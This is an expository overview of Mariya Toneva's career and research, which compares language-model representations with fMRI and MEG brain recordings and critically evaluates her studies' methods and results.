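# Mariya Toneva: career and research on language models and the human brain

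## Who Mariya Toneva is and how models are compared with brains

Mariya Toneva is a computer scientist who compares the human brain with language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict words in text. She is on the faculty of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) in Saarbrücken, Germany, where she leads the Bridging AI and Neuroscience (BrAIN) group. The group gives a model and a person the same story and measures how well the model's internal numbers predict the person's brain activity. It also trains models on brain recordings to find out whether they then predict brain activity and handle language better. Her contributor profile on The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, lists the US National Science Foundation, the German Research Foundation and the European Research Council as supporters of the work.

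Toneva earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and cognitive science at Yale University, where she worked on robots with Brian Scassellati's group; their first joint paper dates from 2011. She then earned a doctorate in a joint programme in machine learning and neural computation at Carnegie Mellon University, advised by Tom Mitchell and Leila Wehbe, with a thesis dated 2021. She next held a C.V. Starr fellowship at the Princeton Neuroscience Institute, where, according to her web page, she studied what episodic memory, the memory of particular past events, contributes to understanding language. She joined the tenure track at MPI-SWS in September 2022, according to the institute's list of appointments, *New faculty* (2025). In 2025 she won a European Research Council grant for a project named BrainAlign.

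The notice for *Data-Driven Transfer of Insight between Brains and AI Systems*, a talk Toneva gave as a doctoral student, explains why researchers might want to connect brains and AI systems directly. Several inventions in AI drew on findings about the brain, but those findings took years to settle and more years to reach engineers, and they came from invasive experiments on animals. No animal has human language, so researchers can't use fruit flies or mice to study how the brain understands a sentence. Toneva proposed linking brain recordings from people directly to AI systems instead.

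### How researchers measure brain alignment

Brain alignment is how well a model's representations predict recordings of brain activity. A representation is the list of numbers that a model computes internally for a word, passage or sound. In *Why do large language models align with human brains*, Toneva (2022) presents measuring brain alignment as two steps, learning a function that predicts the recordings from the representations and then testing it on recordings not used in learning. What the resulting score means depends on the details of how these steps are carried out.

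First, a person lies in a scanner and reads or hears a story. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen across the brain and produces an image about every two seconds. Each image consists of voxels, small cubes of brain tissue. Over the whole session, each voxel yields a series of numbers, y, with one number per image.

The researchers then run the same story through the model and take the representations from one of its layers. Words arrive faster than brain images, so the researchers have to align the two in time. They also have to account for blood flow, which responds several seconds after the neurons do. Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, handle this delay by pairing each image with the representations from the ten seconds before it. Their models produce 768 numbers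 at each time point. With one image every two seconds, ten seconds covers five time points, which gives 3,840 predictors for every voxel. These predictors form a matrix X with one row per image.

The function itself is a ridge regression, which is ordinary linear regression with a penalty on large weights. It finds the weights W that minimise

‖y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the prediction error. The second is the penalty, and λ sets its strength. Without the penalty, a regression with thousands of predictors and perhaps a thousand images could fit the recording perfectly, including its noise, and would then fail to predict responses to new images. Researchers choose λ by cross-validation, trying different values on parts of the training data. They fit separate weights for every voxel of every person because people's brains differ in anatomy and in where functions are located. The fitted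 regression is called an encoding model.

Only the test on fresh data counts. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, use recordings that come in four runs: they hold out one run, fit the weights on the others, predict the run they held out, and repeat until each has had its turn. The score for a voxel is

brain alignment = corr(ŷ, y), where ŷ = XW

Here X and y come from the held-out run, and W comes from the training runs. The function corr is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the prediction and the recording rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation.

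Raw correlations of this kind tend to be low, partly because an fMRI signal also reflects breathing, small head movements, scanner noise and stray thoughts, which can't be predicted from the story. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the highest correlation that this noise allows in a given voxel. Moussa and Toneva divide each voxel's correlation by its ceiling and then average over the voxels in the brain's language regions.

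In an invented example, a model predicts a voxel with a correlation of 0.12, and the noise ceiling there is 0.30. The normalised score is 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.40. In a cleaner voxel with a ceiling of 0.60, the same correlation would give a score of only 0.20, because the model has missed more of the predictable signal. The score is a share of the predictable part of the signal in one small cube of the brain, as one kind of scanner measures it, so 0.40 does not mean that the model accounts for 40% of what the brain is doing.

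The ceiling is only an estimate, and sometimes a poor one. In a 2020 conference abstract on Toneva's page, Bollu, Toneva and Wehbe computed it from how well participants' recordings correlated with one another, and found that their encoding models sometimes exceeded it, which would be impossible with a true ceiling. They also compared linear regression with a small neural network, using representations from BERT, an early and much-studied language model, and found no significant difference over whole brain regions. The network appeared to do better in a few small clusters, so a linear method may miss some of what the model and the brain share.

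A good score involves very little of the model. In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, Finn (2026) recovered the full predictive performance from 1–3% of the dimensions of the models' representations, across three sets of brain recordings from people listening to stories. The directions that predicted brain activity also differed from those along which the representations vary most. A model can therefore have a high alignment score even though most of what happens in it has no known counterpart in the brain.

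In *No country for old linguists*, Elliot Murphy (2026) argues that alignment can narrow down hypotheses about the brain's mechanism but does not identify the mechanism, since an encoding model can pick up features that are present in neural activity without sharing the brain's architecture or algorithm. This seems right for any alignment score, however high. To learn more from a score, researchers have to change something in the model and see whether the score changes.

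### The Harry Potter and Moth Radio Hour recordings

Two public sets of fMRI recordings recur throughout this work. Wehbe, Murphy and colleagues collected the older one at Carnegie Mellon for *Simultaneously Uncovering the Patterns of Brain Regions Involved in Different Story Reading* (2014). Nine people read chapter 9 of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in the scanner, but the researchers discarded one person's data because of artifacts. The roughly 5,000 words appeared one at a time in the centre of a screen for half a second each, and the scanner took one brain image every four words. Reading took about 45 minutes, and Merlin and Toneva report 1,211 images per person.

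Wehbe and colleagues had already built an encoding model, but its inputs did not come from a neural network. They described each word with 195 features, including its length, its part of speech, and which character was doing or feeling what. They used these features to predict brain activity for two 40-second passages, then identified which passage a real recording came from by choosing the closer prediction. They were correct 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Later studies kept the recordings and the regression but replaced the 195 features with a language model's representations.

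The second set comes from *The Moth Radio Hour*, a programme on which people tell stories from their own lives. Six participants both read and listened to the same 11 stories, which yielded 4,028 images for each modality. In the reading sessions each word stayed on screen for exactly as long as it lasted in the audio. With such a design researchers can ask what belongs to language as such and what to the eye or the ear. Chen, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *The cortical representation of language timescales is shared between reading and listening*, used recordings of people reading and hearing the same narratives in this way, and the title gives their answer. (A later and larger Moth collection, with eight listeners and up to 16 hours of audio each, is a different dataset. Moussa and Toneva train speech models on it.)

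Groups of eight and six people are small by the standards of psychology, but they are acceptable here because researchers have to fit an encoding model to each brain separately, so the amount of data per person matters more than the number of people. Merlin and Toneva count both datasets among the largest public ones by that measure. The drawback is a narrow range of material. All eight Harry Potter readers already knew the books or the films, and a result from one chapter of a children's novel may not carry over to a legal contract or a conversation.

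### Alignment with brains and alignment with values

In AI safety, "alignment" usually means getting an AI system to act on human intentions or values. Brain alignment is a correlation between predicted and recorded brain activity, corr(ŷ, y). It doesn't measure how a model behaves, so a model could score well and still give dangerous advice.

Public descriptions of Toneva's work sometimes bring the two close together. The Transmitter writes that her work should guide the creation of "more human-aligned AI systems". In ELLIS's *Spotlight on Mariya Toneva* (2025), a short profile by a European network of AI researchers, Toneva describes the aim as bringing language models closer to human understanding by "directly aligning them with the human brain", so the goal there is comprehension. MPI-SWS's *Tenure-track Openings at Computer Science MPIs*, a news page that also announces the BrainAlign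 grant, lists understanding human intent among the things that are hard for current systems, but a system could understand what someone wants and still not do it.

Merlin and Toneva mention that some researchers expect brain-aligned models to be safer and more trustworthy, which would connect the two senses. Their experiments do not test this hypothesis, because the tasks they use measure grammar, meaning, reasoning and other language skills.

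### Robots at Yale and scenes at Carnegie Mellon

Toneva's first publications were about how people respond to machines that have some human features and lack others, not about language models or brain scans. In a 2011 paper, Toneva, Scassellati and three colleagues tested whether a robot's gaze reflexively shifts a person's attention, as a human gaze does. It did not, whether the robot looked fairly human or hardly human. A 2014 paper used robots to study how people sort others into groups, and found that copying another's behaviour mattered more than looking alike.

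The largest of these studies was about teaching. In *The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains* (2012), Leyzberg, Spaulding and colleagues, including Toneva as third author, asked 100 people, most of them Yale students, to solve four nonograms. These are logic puzzles in which the player shades boxes on a grid to match numbers along its edges. The program interrupted each puzzle three times with a short lesson on strategy. One group of about 20 got no lessons. In three other groups, software chose a lesson on whichever applicable skill the player seemed weakest in. One of these groups got the lessons from a voice, one from a video of a robot, and one from the robot itself, a small yellow snowman-shaped machine called Keepon. The last group also had the robot in the room but got randomly chosen lessons.

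| Group | Mean time on the fourth puzzle (minutes) |
|---|---|
| No lessons | 11.6 |
| Robot present, random lessons | 10.3 |
| Voice, personalised lessons | 9.1 |
| Video of robot, personalised lessons | 8.7 |
| Robot present, personalised lessons | 7.6 |

The fourth puzzle was the first one rotated by 90 degrees, which nobody appeared to notice, so the difference between the two solving times shows how much a person had learned. Leyzberg and colleagues report a mean gain of 5.8 minutes with the robot in the room, against 3.9 with the video and 3.4 with the voice. The advantage over the video only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), and the paper's group averages, which fall from 12.7 minutes to 7.6, imply a gain of 5.1 rather than 5.8. The effect is plausible but less certain than the title suggests. People who got random lessons from the robot also did worse on average than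 people who got well-chosen lessons from a voice alone, so the robot's presence did not make up for poorly chosen lessons. Leyzberg and colleagues suggest that a body might help because it is novel or seems more authoritative, but they leave the question open.

Toneva's research on the brain began at Carnegie Mellon with vision. In 2014, at a workshop for women in machine learning, she presented work with Elissa Aminoff, Abhinav Gupta and Michael Tarr on NEIL (Never Ending Image Learner), a program that gathers pictures from the web and describes scenes by 84 visual attributes. The 39 attributes that best captured the variation in NEIL's scores matched fMRI activity in a scene-processing region in every participant. The full set of 84 did not, and neither did 39 attributes picked at random.

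The full study followed a year later. In *Applying artificial vision models to human scene understanding*, Aminoff, Toneva and colleagues (2015) showed people in a scanner 100 photographs of scenes, six times each, and analysed data from nine participants. Unlike an encoding model, their method involves no regression. For each of the 4,950 possible pairs of scenes, the researchers computed how similar the two patterns of brain activity were and how similar the scenes were according to a computer-vision model. They then correlated the two sets of similarities. They did the same with similarity ratings from people online. The method avoids fitting thousands of weights, but it gives no extra weight to the features that matter most to the brain.

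The best-matching model depended on the region. In two of the three scene-selective regions, the parahippocampal place area and the transverse occipital sulcus, the leading models were NEIL and SUN, which describe scenes by attributes of medium or high complexity. In the third, the retrosplenial complex, it was GIST, a much simpler model that records the orientation of edges at different scales and positions. The best models also accounted for the brain data better than people's judgements of which scenes looked alike, which suggests that introspection is a poor guide to what these regions encode. But the overall correspondence between models and brain responses was weak, as an editorial on the collection in which the study appeared, *Integrating Computational and Neural Findings in Visual Object Perception*, noted. *Applying artificial vision models* describes itself as a first step that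 can help choose between models but cannot identify particular visual features.

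## The doctorate at Carnegie Mellon

Toneva's doctoral programme combined machine learning with neural computation, and her two advisors had already worked together on both. In 2008 the machine-learning researcher Tom Mitchell and his colleagues published a study in *Science* that predicted people's fMRI activity for concrete nouns from the nouns' meanings. Such predictions are noisy, so the researchers scored them with a matching test. Wehbe and colleagues later used the same kind of test to tell Harry Potter passages apart, and most of the studies below use some version of it.

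Leila Wehbe brought natural text to this research. She had used both fMRI and magnetoencephalography (MEG) to record people reading the Harry Potter chapter. MEG measures the brain's magnetic fields millisecond by millisecond but locates activity less precisely than fMRI. In 2014 Wehbe, Mitchell and two co-authors related the MEG recordings to a neural network trained on Harry Potter fan fiction. Toneva's early work with Mitchell also used MEG. In a 2018 conference abstract listed on Toneva's web page, they and three colleagues compared active sentences with passive ones with the same meaning. A model that combined words by grammatical structure matched the recordings for longer than models based on word order or on an unordered list of words.

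Toneva's thesis, *Bridging Language in Machines with Language in the Brain* (2021), makes the case already described for linking brain recordings directly to language models, and claims that this benefits both neuroscience and AI. Neuroscientists can use the models to study how the brain combines meanings and how a task affects the result. For AI, Toneva claims "the first evidence" that brain recordings of people reading can help a language model generalise. The studies behind the thesis support the claim about neuroscience better than the claim about AI. They also used models from 2018 and 2019 that later systems have long surpassed, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

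### Using the brain to interpret language models

Earlier researchers had used neural networks to learn about the brain. In *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing*, Toneva and Wehbe (2019) instead used existing knowledge of the brain to learn about networks. They relied on a 2011 fMRI study that found two groups of language regions. One group responds consistently to both disconnected words and sentences or paragraphs, while the other responds consistently only to sentences and paragraphs. If a model's representation predicts activity in the second group, it probably contains information about longer stretches of text.

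They compared four models. ELMo has two recurrent layers, which process a text word by word and carry a running summary forward. BERT and Transformer-XL are transformers with 12 and 19 layers, respectively. Each layer of a transformer uses attention, which computes a new representation of a word as a weighted average over the words in the passage. The network learns how to set the weights. Transformer-XL also has a recurrent element that lets it use text from before the current passage. The Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) averages the words of a passage and turns the average into a single list of numbers.

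Toneva and Wehbe gave each model the Harry Potter chapter, varied the number of preceding words it could use, and used each layer to predict the fMRI recordings of eight readers. The matching test used stretches of 20 brain images because a single image is too noisy. They first checked the method on MEG recordings from three people. ELMo's representation of a single word predicted some of the same activity as the word's length did, over the visual cortex from about 100 milliseconds after the word appeared. It also predicted some of the same activity as the word's part of speech did, at the front of the head at around 200 milliseconds. Both results agreed with earlier findings on when and where the brain processes these properties.

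With ten words of context, ELMo, BERT and Transformer-XL predicted activity in parts of both groups of regions. USE predicted much less, and almost nothing in the regions that also respond to single words, probably because averaging obscures the most recent word. In the three models with several layers, the middle layers predicted brain activity best once the context exceeded 15 words. The deepest layers improved sharply over roughly the first ten words and then got worse. Only Transformer-XL kept improving as the context grew, as its designers intended. Toneva and Wehbe warn against ranking the models by these scores, since different networks may organise the same information differently. They draw conclusions only from changing one thing at a time within a network.

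They then changed BERT itself. Attention computes its weights from two matrices, usually called queries (Q) and keys (K), and applies them to a third, the values (V):

attention = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Here d is the length of each key, and softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Toneva and Wehbe set the parameters that produce Q and K to zero. Every score is then zero, so every word gets the same weight and the layer takes a plain average. They did this to one layer at a time, leaving the rest of BERT unchanged. The change made brain predictions worse in most of the deeper layers. To the researchers' surprise, it improved predictions in layers 1 to 6 for contexts of up to 25 words.

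Toneva and Wehbe used 13 existing grammar tests to check whether the change also improved BERT's handling of language. Most of the tests check whether a verb agrees with its subject. The researchers hide the verb in a sentence such as "the boats near the pier are old" and see whether BERT scores "are" higher than "is". The table shows accuracy in per cent for three of the tests. The last column is a plain average over all 13, calculated from the published scores.

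| Layer altered | Verb after a prepositional phrase | Verb after an object relative clause | Verb inside an object relative clause without "that" | Average of 13 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 89 | 79 | 88.5 |
| 1 | 86 | 87 | 83 | 88.3 |
| 2 | 93 | 91 | 72 | 88.2 |
| 3 | 88 | 90 | 70 | 87.5 |
| 4 | 86 | 86 | 69 | 85.2 |
| 5 | 80 | 83 | 74 | 85.0 |
| 6 | 88 | 92 | 74 | 88.8 |
| 11 | 82 | 86 | 72 | 86.2 |

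Toneva and Wehbe report that the altered models significantly outperformed the original on 8 of the 13 tests and matched it on 4 more. But this count uses the best altered model for each test. On average, altering layer 1, 2 or 6 made almost no difference. Altering layer 4 or 5 lowered the average score by more than three points, a larger drop than from altering layer 11, which they had chosen for contrast because the change hurt its brain predictions most. So a change that improved brain prediction sometimes raised grammar scores and sometimes lowered them. They conclude cautiously that better alignment with the brain "may lead to" better language understanding. The thesis's claim about AI appears to rest on this experiment, whose scores support it only weakly.

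### Training BERT on brain recordings

Toneva and Wehbe had used the recordings to choose which of BERT's layers to alter, without training the model on them. In a second paper that year, *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models*, Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe (2019) trained BERT directly on the recordings, an early form of what Toneva's group later called brain-tuning.

For each fMRI image, BERT received the 20 words shown in the previous ten seconds. A linear layer on top turned BERT's summary of those words into a prediction for every voxel. The researchers trained only this layer for ten passes through the data, then trained all of BERT for another 20. The comparison model had the same linear layer on an unchanged BERT. They tested both models on a run of the experiment left out of training. For MEG, the model predicted 6,120 numbers for each content word, one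 for each of 306 sensors in each of 20 time windows.

For the nine fMRI readers, the trained models predicted activity better than unchanged BERT, mostly in regions associated with language. To test whether the models had only learned patterns specific to one person's brain, Schwartz and colleagues trained BERT on the person whose activity was easiest to predict, froze it, and fitted only a new linear layer for each of the others. It still predicted their activity better than unchanged BERT did, so some of what it had learned applied to other people. All nine had read the same chapter, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gain would carry over to a different text.

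Combining the two kinds of recording had mixed results. Training on MEG and then fMRI slightly improved predictions for some participants and left them unchanged or worse for others, although predictions in the language regions improved for many of them. A single model trained on everyone's fMRI and MEG data did better than unchanged BERT but no better than models trained for each person.

Retraining a network on a small, noisy dataset could easily have damaged its other abilities, so Schwartz and colleagues tested the MEG-then-fMRI model and the joint model on GLUE, a standard collection of language tests at the time. The MEG-then-fMRI model improved from 89.0 to 91.7 on matching questions to passages that answer them and from 61.0 to 65.4 on judging whether one sentence follows from another. It got slightly worse at judging how similar two sentences are, from 89.7 to 89.3. The joint model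 lost more than a point on judging whether film reviews were positive. The researchers concluded that the training did no harm and left open whether it helped, which seems fair for differences of this size.

They also tried to find out what had changed inside BERT. Predictions had changed most for passages with verbs of movement and, less clearly, for commands. They compared 146 changed examples with 1,022 others and call the comparison preliminary.

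### Separating composed meaning from word meaning

In *Combining computational controls with natural text reveals new aspects of meaning composition*, Toneva, Mitchell and Wehbe (2022) use the term "supra-word meaning" for what a combination of words means beyond the meanings of the individual words. For example, "Mary finished the apple" implies that Mary ate it, although no word in the sentence means "eat", and "green banana" implies that the banana is unripe. Linguists usually study one type of supra-word meaning at a time, using specially written sentences. Toneva and colleagues wanted to locate many types at once in the brains of people reading an ordinary story.

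A model's representation of a passage was an obvious tool, but it mixes the combined meaning with a good deal of information about single words. If it predicts activity in a brain region, the region may be responding only to the last word or two. The researchers therefore removed the single words. They took ELMo's context representation c for the words up to the previous one, fitted a linear regression ĝ that predicted c from the separate representations w of the latest 25 words, and kept what the regression couldn't predict:

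residual = c(t−1) − ĝ(w(t), w(t−1), …, w(t−24))

Here t is the position of the current word. ELMo combines words nonlinearly, so a linear function of the separate words can't fully reproduce the result. Toneva and colleagues use the remainder as a stand-in for supra-word meaning, and acknowledge that it is imperfect. The regression removes only linear traces of single words. If ELMo transforms one word nonlinearly without combining it with others, that information may stay in the remainder.

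In the fMRI recordings of nine Harry Potter readers, the full context representation predicted activity in all eight language and meaning regions examined. The residual predicted a significant share of the activity in only two, the anterior and posterior temporal lobes, on both sides of the brain. The anterior temporal lobe was already a leading candidate for where the brain combines meanings. Several theories had treated the posterior temporal lobe mainly as a place for the meanings of single words, and this result suggests that it does more. The residual did not significantly predict activity in the inferior frontal gyrus, another region that theorists connect with combining words, but this is weaker evidence because the test may have lacked the power to detect an effect.

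The researchers found the same two temporal regions in recordings of six other people who had watched the film *Hidden Figures*, and again when they replaced ELMo with GPT-2, an early transformer from OpenAI. That makes the fMRI finding one of the better-supported results of the doctorate. It is still unknown what information in the residual predicts the activity. A complete list of the residual's contents wouldn't answer this, because any item on it might be irrelevant to the brain. Toneva and colleagues propose labelling the story for each candidate type of information, removing the candidates from the residual in every combination, and observing how the prediction changes.

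With MEG, by contrast, the residual did not predict the signal at any sensor or any moment in eight people reading the same chapter, although the full context representation predicted it well. The result was the same with GPT-2, and in one person who listened to 70 minutes of spoken stories. Information specific to the current word, or to the one before it, did predict the MEG signal, so the full context representation probably predicted it because of the recent words it contained.

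Toneva and colleagues favour an explanation based on what MEG and fMRI detect. MEG mainly detects currents that flow in step through many pyramidal cells, a common type of neuron in the cortex. fMRI detects changes in blood oxygen, which follow from energy use whether or not the cells fire in step. On this view, working a new word into a sentence produces synchronised activity, which MEG can detect. Holding on to the resulting meaning may depend on unsynchronised firing or some other process that uses energy but produces no clear magnetic signal.

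This is a hypothesis built on a null result. The signal might be too widely spread for MEG to resolve, but the researchers think this unlikely because the residual predicted activity in 5–10% of cortical voxels, many of them in the folds of the cortex, where MEG is sensitive. A false negative is harder to rule out because they had only one listener besides the eight readers, and they call for larger replications. If the result holds, some earlier findings from MEG and electrodes may reflect the process of combining words rather than the resulting meaning. Devices that decode speech from electrical signals might also miss part of what a person means. Toneva and colleagues published the final version in *Nature Computational Science* in November 2022, after she had left Carnegie Mellon.

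### How a question changes the response to a word

Meaning also depends on what a person is trying to do. In *Modeling Task Effects on Meaning Representation in the Brain*, Toneva, Stretcu and colleagues (2020) reanalysed MEG recordings from six of the original nine participants, who saw 60 nouns with line drawings and answered the same 20 yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether the thing was man-made. They represented each noun by online workers' ratings of it on 198 other questions, and each question by the ratings that 60 other nouns had received on it. These ratings predicted the recordings better than BERT's representations did, possibly because BERT captured too little about the size and look of objects.

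They compared four accounts of the brain's response, in which it depends on the noun alone, the question alone, the sum of the two, or the noun with the features relevant to the question given more weight. They fitted a regression for each account and tested it on nouns and questions not used in training. Adding the question to the noun improved the predictions mainly between 475 and 550 milliseconds after the word appeared. In the left temporal lobe, reweighting the features gave better predictions than the sum at 600 to 650 milliseconds, but the two predicted equally well when averaged over all sensors.

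Researchers generally think that the brain finishes processing a word's meaning by about 600 milliseconds. Toneva and colleagues concluded that only the end of this process depends on the task. Their finding that the task affects the end looks sound, but the data don't rule out earlier effects. Each pairing of question and noun occurred just once, so there were no repetitions to average, and the effects were small. They acknowledge that they may have missed other effects.

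### Example forgetting

During her doctorate, Toneva interned at Microsoft Research Montreal, where she worked with Alessandro Sordoni, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Gordon and two others on a widely used paper about how image classifiers learn, rather than about the brain. Engineers knew that a network trained on a new task often loses its ability to do an old one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) looked for a similar effect within a single task in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*.

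A forgetting event happens when a network classifies a training example correctly at one step and wrongly at the next. Checking every example after every step would take too long, so the researchers checked each one only when it came up for training. They called an example unforgettable if the network learned it at some point and never got it wrong again. They found many unforgettable examples, and could remove a large part of each dataset, starting with the least forgotten examples, without a noticeable loss of accuracy on new images.

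| Dataset | Unforgettable examples | Share removable without noticeable loss |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 91.7% | 80% |
| MNIST with the pixels rearranged | 75.3% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | 31.3% | 30% |

Removing the same number of CIFAR-10 examples at random quickly made the network worse. The unforgettable pictures tended to be obvious ones, such as a plane against a clear sky, while the most forgotten tended to be odd or ambiguous. When the researchers gave 20% of the CIFAR-10 images random labels, the mislabelled images were among the most forgotten, and none of them was unforgettable. A frequently forgotten image may therefore be a valuable hard case or a mistake in the data, and the count alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

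The counts were similar from one training run to the next, with an average correlation of 0.89, but getting them requires first training a network on all the data. To reduce the computation, Toneva and colleagues took the ranking from a network that trained in two hours and used it to choose data for one that took eight. The larger network still performed almost as well with 30% of the images removed. They tested this only on small image datasets and left text and speech to later work.

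Other researchers have since built on the idea. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes both the forgetting event and a later measure, second-split forgetting time. To compute it, researchers train a network on one part of a dataset, continue training it on the other part, and record when it forgets each of the original examples. The survey also covers work on forgetting and privacy, specifically whether an outsider can tell that a particular record was in the training data.

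## Princeton and the new group in Saarbrücken: why models predict brain activity

At the Princeton Neuroscience Institute, Toneva worked with Ken Norman and Uri Hasson on how people use memories of earlier events to understand language. She and eight colleagues described one experiment in a 2022 conference abstract, which is on her web page. They asked people who had recently read a novel to recall each chapter, with a passage from its start as a cue. They then used a language model to turn each recollection and each chapter into numbers, and compared the two to measure how precise the recollection was. In the preliminary results, participants recalled a number of events with high precision, and an event's position in the chapter made no detectable difference.

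### Dividing stories into events with GPT-3

People experience a day as a series of events, such as a train ride and then a meal in a restaurant. To study this, psychologists play a story and ask listeners to press a key whenever one meaningful unit ends and another begins. Listeners disagree a good deal, so researchers average over many of them, which is impractical for a 15-hour audiobook. In *Large language models can segment narrative events similarly to humans* (2023), Michelmann, Norman and colleagues, including Toneva, tested whether GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of the time, could mark these boundaries instead.

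They asked GPT-3, without showing it any examples, to copy a story word for word and start a new line whenever an event ended. In a second version of the prompt, they asked for "long" events. They used three stories that people had already divided into events by pressing a key. For "Pieman", which lasts seven and a half minutes, they had key presses from 205 people who had heard it twice. They had 30 to 42 people for each quarter of the half-hour "Monkey in the Middle", and only ten for "Tunnel Under the World". The consensus consisted of the moments when many people pressed the key at the same time.

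The distance between two divisions of a story is the share of sentence breaks at which only one has a boundary. The table gives average distances to the consensus, so lower is better. It leaves out "Tunnel Under the World", which had too few listeners for this comparison.

| Story | Individual people | GPT-3 | GPT-3, "long" events |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pieman", first hearing | 0.281 | 0.261 | 0.230 |
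| "Pieman", second hearing | 0.252 | 0.246 | 0.199 |
| "Monkey in the Middle" | 0.302 | 0.249 | 0.187 |

In every row, GPT-3 was closer to the consensus than the average person was, although with the original prompt the difference on the second hearing of "Pieman" was not significant. But this measure favours anyone who marks few boundaries. The published distances imply that "Pieman" has 94 sentence breaks and that the consensus has 19 or 20 boundaries. Someone who never pressed the key would therefore score about 0.20 or 0.21, better than both the average person and GPT-3 with the original prompt.

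A shuffling test gives stronger evidence because it keeps the number of boundaries fixed. Michelmann and colleagues compared GPT-3's distance with those from 100,000 random reorderings of the sentences. With the original prompt, GPT-3 did better than chance on all three stories, although some repeat runs on "Monkey in the Middle" fell just short of significance. So GPT-3 puts its boundaries in roughly the right places, but it is less clear that it does so better than a typical listener. The researchers still regard human judgements as the gold standard. *Event segmentation applications in large language model enabled automated recall assessments* (2025) applies the approach to written stories and transcripts of people recalling them, aiming to automate memory tests.

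According to one theory, people perceive a boundary between events when their predictions about the current event begin to fail. Language models also learn by predicting what comes next, so prediction might explain some of the resemblance between models and people. Toneva's new group was already using brain recordings to study this question.

### The group in Saarbrücken

In July 2022, two months before Toneva moved to Saarbrücken, the German Research Foundation agreed to fund ARENA, a research unit in which she and six other principal investigators study how brains and machines organise knowledge at different levels of abstraction. In February 2023 it also funded a research training group on models of language, vision and action that combine neural networks with explicit knowledge. Toneva runs the group with 12 other faculty members in Saarbrücken.

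Gabriele Merlin studied computer science in Cagliari and Pisa before starting a doctorate at the institute. According to Merlin's web page, Krishna Gummadi is the adviser, but Merlin works with Toneva in the BrAIN group. An early project examined what image models keep and lose when engineers train them further for a new task. Camila Kolling worked with Gummadi, Toneva and two others on a way to measure how similarly two models represent a single input. Existing measures gave only an average over many inputs. The new measure can help find inputs that a model is likely to misclassify. Omer Moussa trains speech models on brain recordings. Subba Reddy Oota, from Inria Bordeaux, came as a research intern, and Khai Loong Aw worked with the group while at Singapore Management University.

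Merlin, Oota and Aw each led work on why language models predict brain activity. In another 2022 paper, Toneva and four colleagues proposed a method for testing whether the properties of a text affect two brain regions in the same way, because a model can predict activity in both regions well for different reasons.

### Is next-word prediction the reason?

By 2022, several research groups had found that models better at predicting the next word also tend to predict brain activity better. Some took this as evidence for predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what is coming and corrects itself when it is wrong. On this view, models resemble brains because they have the same objective.

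Aw and Toneva (2022), in *Training language models to summarize narratives improves brain alignment*, looked for a case in which brain alignment improves but word prediction does not. They took four models designed for long texts (BART, LED, BigBird and LongT5) and compared each with a version further trained on BookSum, a collection of book chapters and human-written summaries. The chapters average more than 5,000 words, and none are from Harry Potter. They then used all eight models to predict the recordings of the eight Harry Potter readers, giving the models between 1 and 1,000 words of context.

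All four models predicted brain activity significantly better after the summary training. The improvement appeared only with contexts of 20 words or more, which suggests it came from connecting information across the text. To measure word prediction, Aw and Toneva froze each model and trained only a small added layer to fill in missing words from the same chapter. After the summary training, BigBird and LED predicted words worse, BART did about the same, and only LongT5 improved. So better word prediction can't explain the better brain alignment in three of the four models.

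Training BART to summarise news articles did not raise its alignment substantially, so learning to summarise is not enough. The researchers also trained models on BookSum as ordinary text, without the summaries, and concluded that exposure to stories did not explain the improvement either. The improvement was larger for brain images recorded while people read about characters than while they read about emotions or movement.

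Aw and Toneva conclude that the models had developed a deeper understanding of the story. This goes further than the evidence, because they did not test the models' comprehension directly. They also reduced each representation to its ten strongest components before fitting the regression, so the summary training may have strengthened information the models already had rather than added new information.

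Alignment peaked at about 500 words of context, compared with about 50 for the older models in Toneva's doctoral work. Aw and Toneva attribute the difference to the newer models' design, because alignment peaked at the same context length with or without the summary training. Two of the models can take in up to 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words), but context beyond about 500 words did not improve alignment further.

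Merlin and Toneva (2022), in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, tried to separate word prediction from two other kinds of information. One is the meaning of each word taken alone. The other is what depends on several words together, as in the difference between "Harry throws the broom" and "The broom throws Harry". They used three versions of GPT-2 and the same Harry Potter recordings, and changed the models in two ways. First, they scrambled the order of the words in each 20-word input, which leaves the individual words intact. Second, they trained each model further on three quarters of the chapter and tested it on the remaining quarter. They then combined the brain-alignment scores in a double subtraction:

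residual = (tuned − tuned with scrambled input) − (original − original with scrambled input)

The meanings of individual words cancel out within each pair of brackets, because scrambling does not affect them. To cancel out word prediction as well, Merlin and Toneva chose a point in the further training when scrambling harmed the tuned model's word prediction about as much as the original's. Any remaining alignment should then come from something else, such as information that depends on several words.

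In all three models, some alignment remained in two language regions, the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus. But the statistical support is weak. The result for the inferior frontal gyrus (p = 0.027) was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing several regions. The subtraction also assumes that brain alignment rises in a straight line with word prediction, but the correlation between the two was only 0.61. The effect was smaller in larger models, probably because they learn little from a single chapter.

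A simpler comparison in the same study may be more informative. With scrambled input, the tuned model predicted words better than the original model did with normal input, but predicted brain activity worse. So better word prediction doesn't guarantee better brain alignment. Neither study shows that training on word prediction is unimportant, since all these models first learned language by predicting words.

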